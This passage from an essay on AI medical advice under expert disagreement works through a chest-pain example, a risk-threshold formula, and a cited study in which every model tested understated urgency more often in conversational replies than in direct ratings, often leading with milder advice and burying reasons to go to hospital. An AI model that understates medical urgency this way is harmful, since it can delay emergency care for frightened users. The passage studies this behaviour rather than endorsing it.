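A critic could object that a deployed model must still give the man with chest tightness a single reply, and that a careful record of what physicians think doesn't help him unless it leads to advice. On this view, preserving disagreement only postpones the decision about what the model should say until somebody sets its default behaviour.

The usual reply to expert disagreement is that one answer can include conditions. Two physicians who disagreed only because they had pictured different patients could both accept "If the chest pain has lasted more than a few minutes, call an ambulance now." An answer can also state uncertainty. Physicians who disagree about whether the cause is heartburn may all accept "This could be heartburn, but nobody can rule out a heart attack from a message, so call now."

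This reply works when experts would agree once they knew the facts. It doesn't work when they disagree about how much risk justifies an ambulance. Suppose a physician considers a delayed response to a heart attack $h$ times as bad as an unnecessary call. Calling is then the better choice if the probability of a heart attack is above

$$\frac{1}{1+h}$$

With $h = 50$ the threshold is about 2%, and with $h = 10$ it is about 9%. Two physicians who both put the risk at 5% would give opposite advice if one used $h = 50$ and the other used $h = 10$. The model could state the risk and let the man decide, but he may be frightened and have little time, so the reply needs a default recommendation.

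Conditional answers can also make urgent advice easy to miss. Linzmayer and colleagues asked the same models to choose a level of urgency for 527 clear cases and, separately, to reply to those cases as they would to a user. Every model understated the urgency more often in its conversational replies. The share of cases understated rose from 7.1% to 25.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 8.5% to 17.8% for GPT-5.4. In emergencies, the replies often began with milder advice, such as contacting a doctor, and listed the reasons to go to hospital only later.

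Part of this shift may come from how the judge, GPT-4.1, interpreted conditional advice. Two of the researchers who labelled a sample of replies agreed on how urgent they were only 73.3% of the time, so people also read such replies differently. Patients might too, which is a problem in itself. Answer B has the same weakness. It tells the man to wait for the pain to get worse, when the half hour he has already mentioned is a reason to call.
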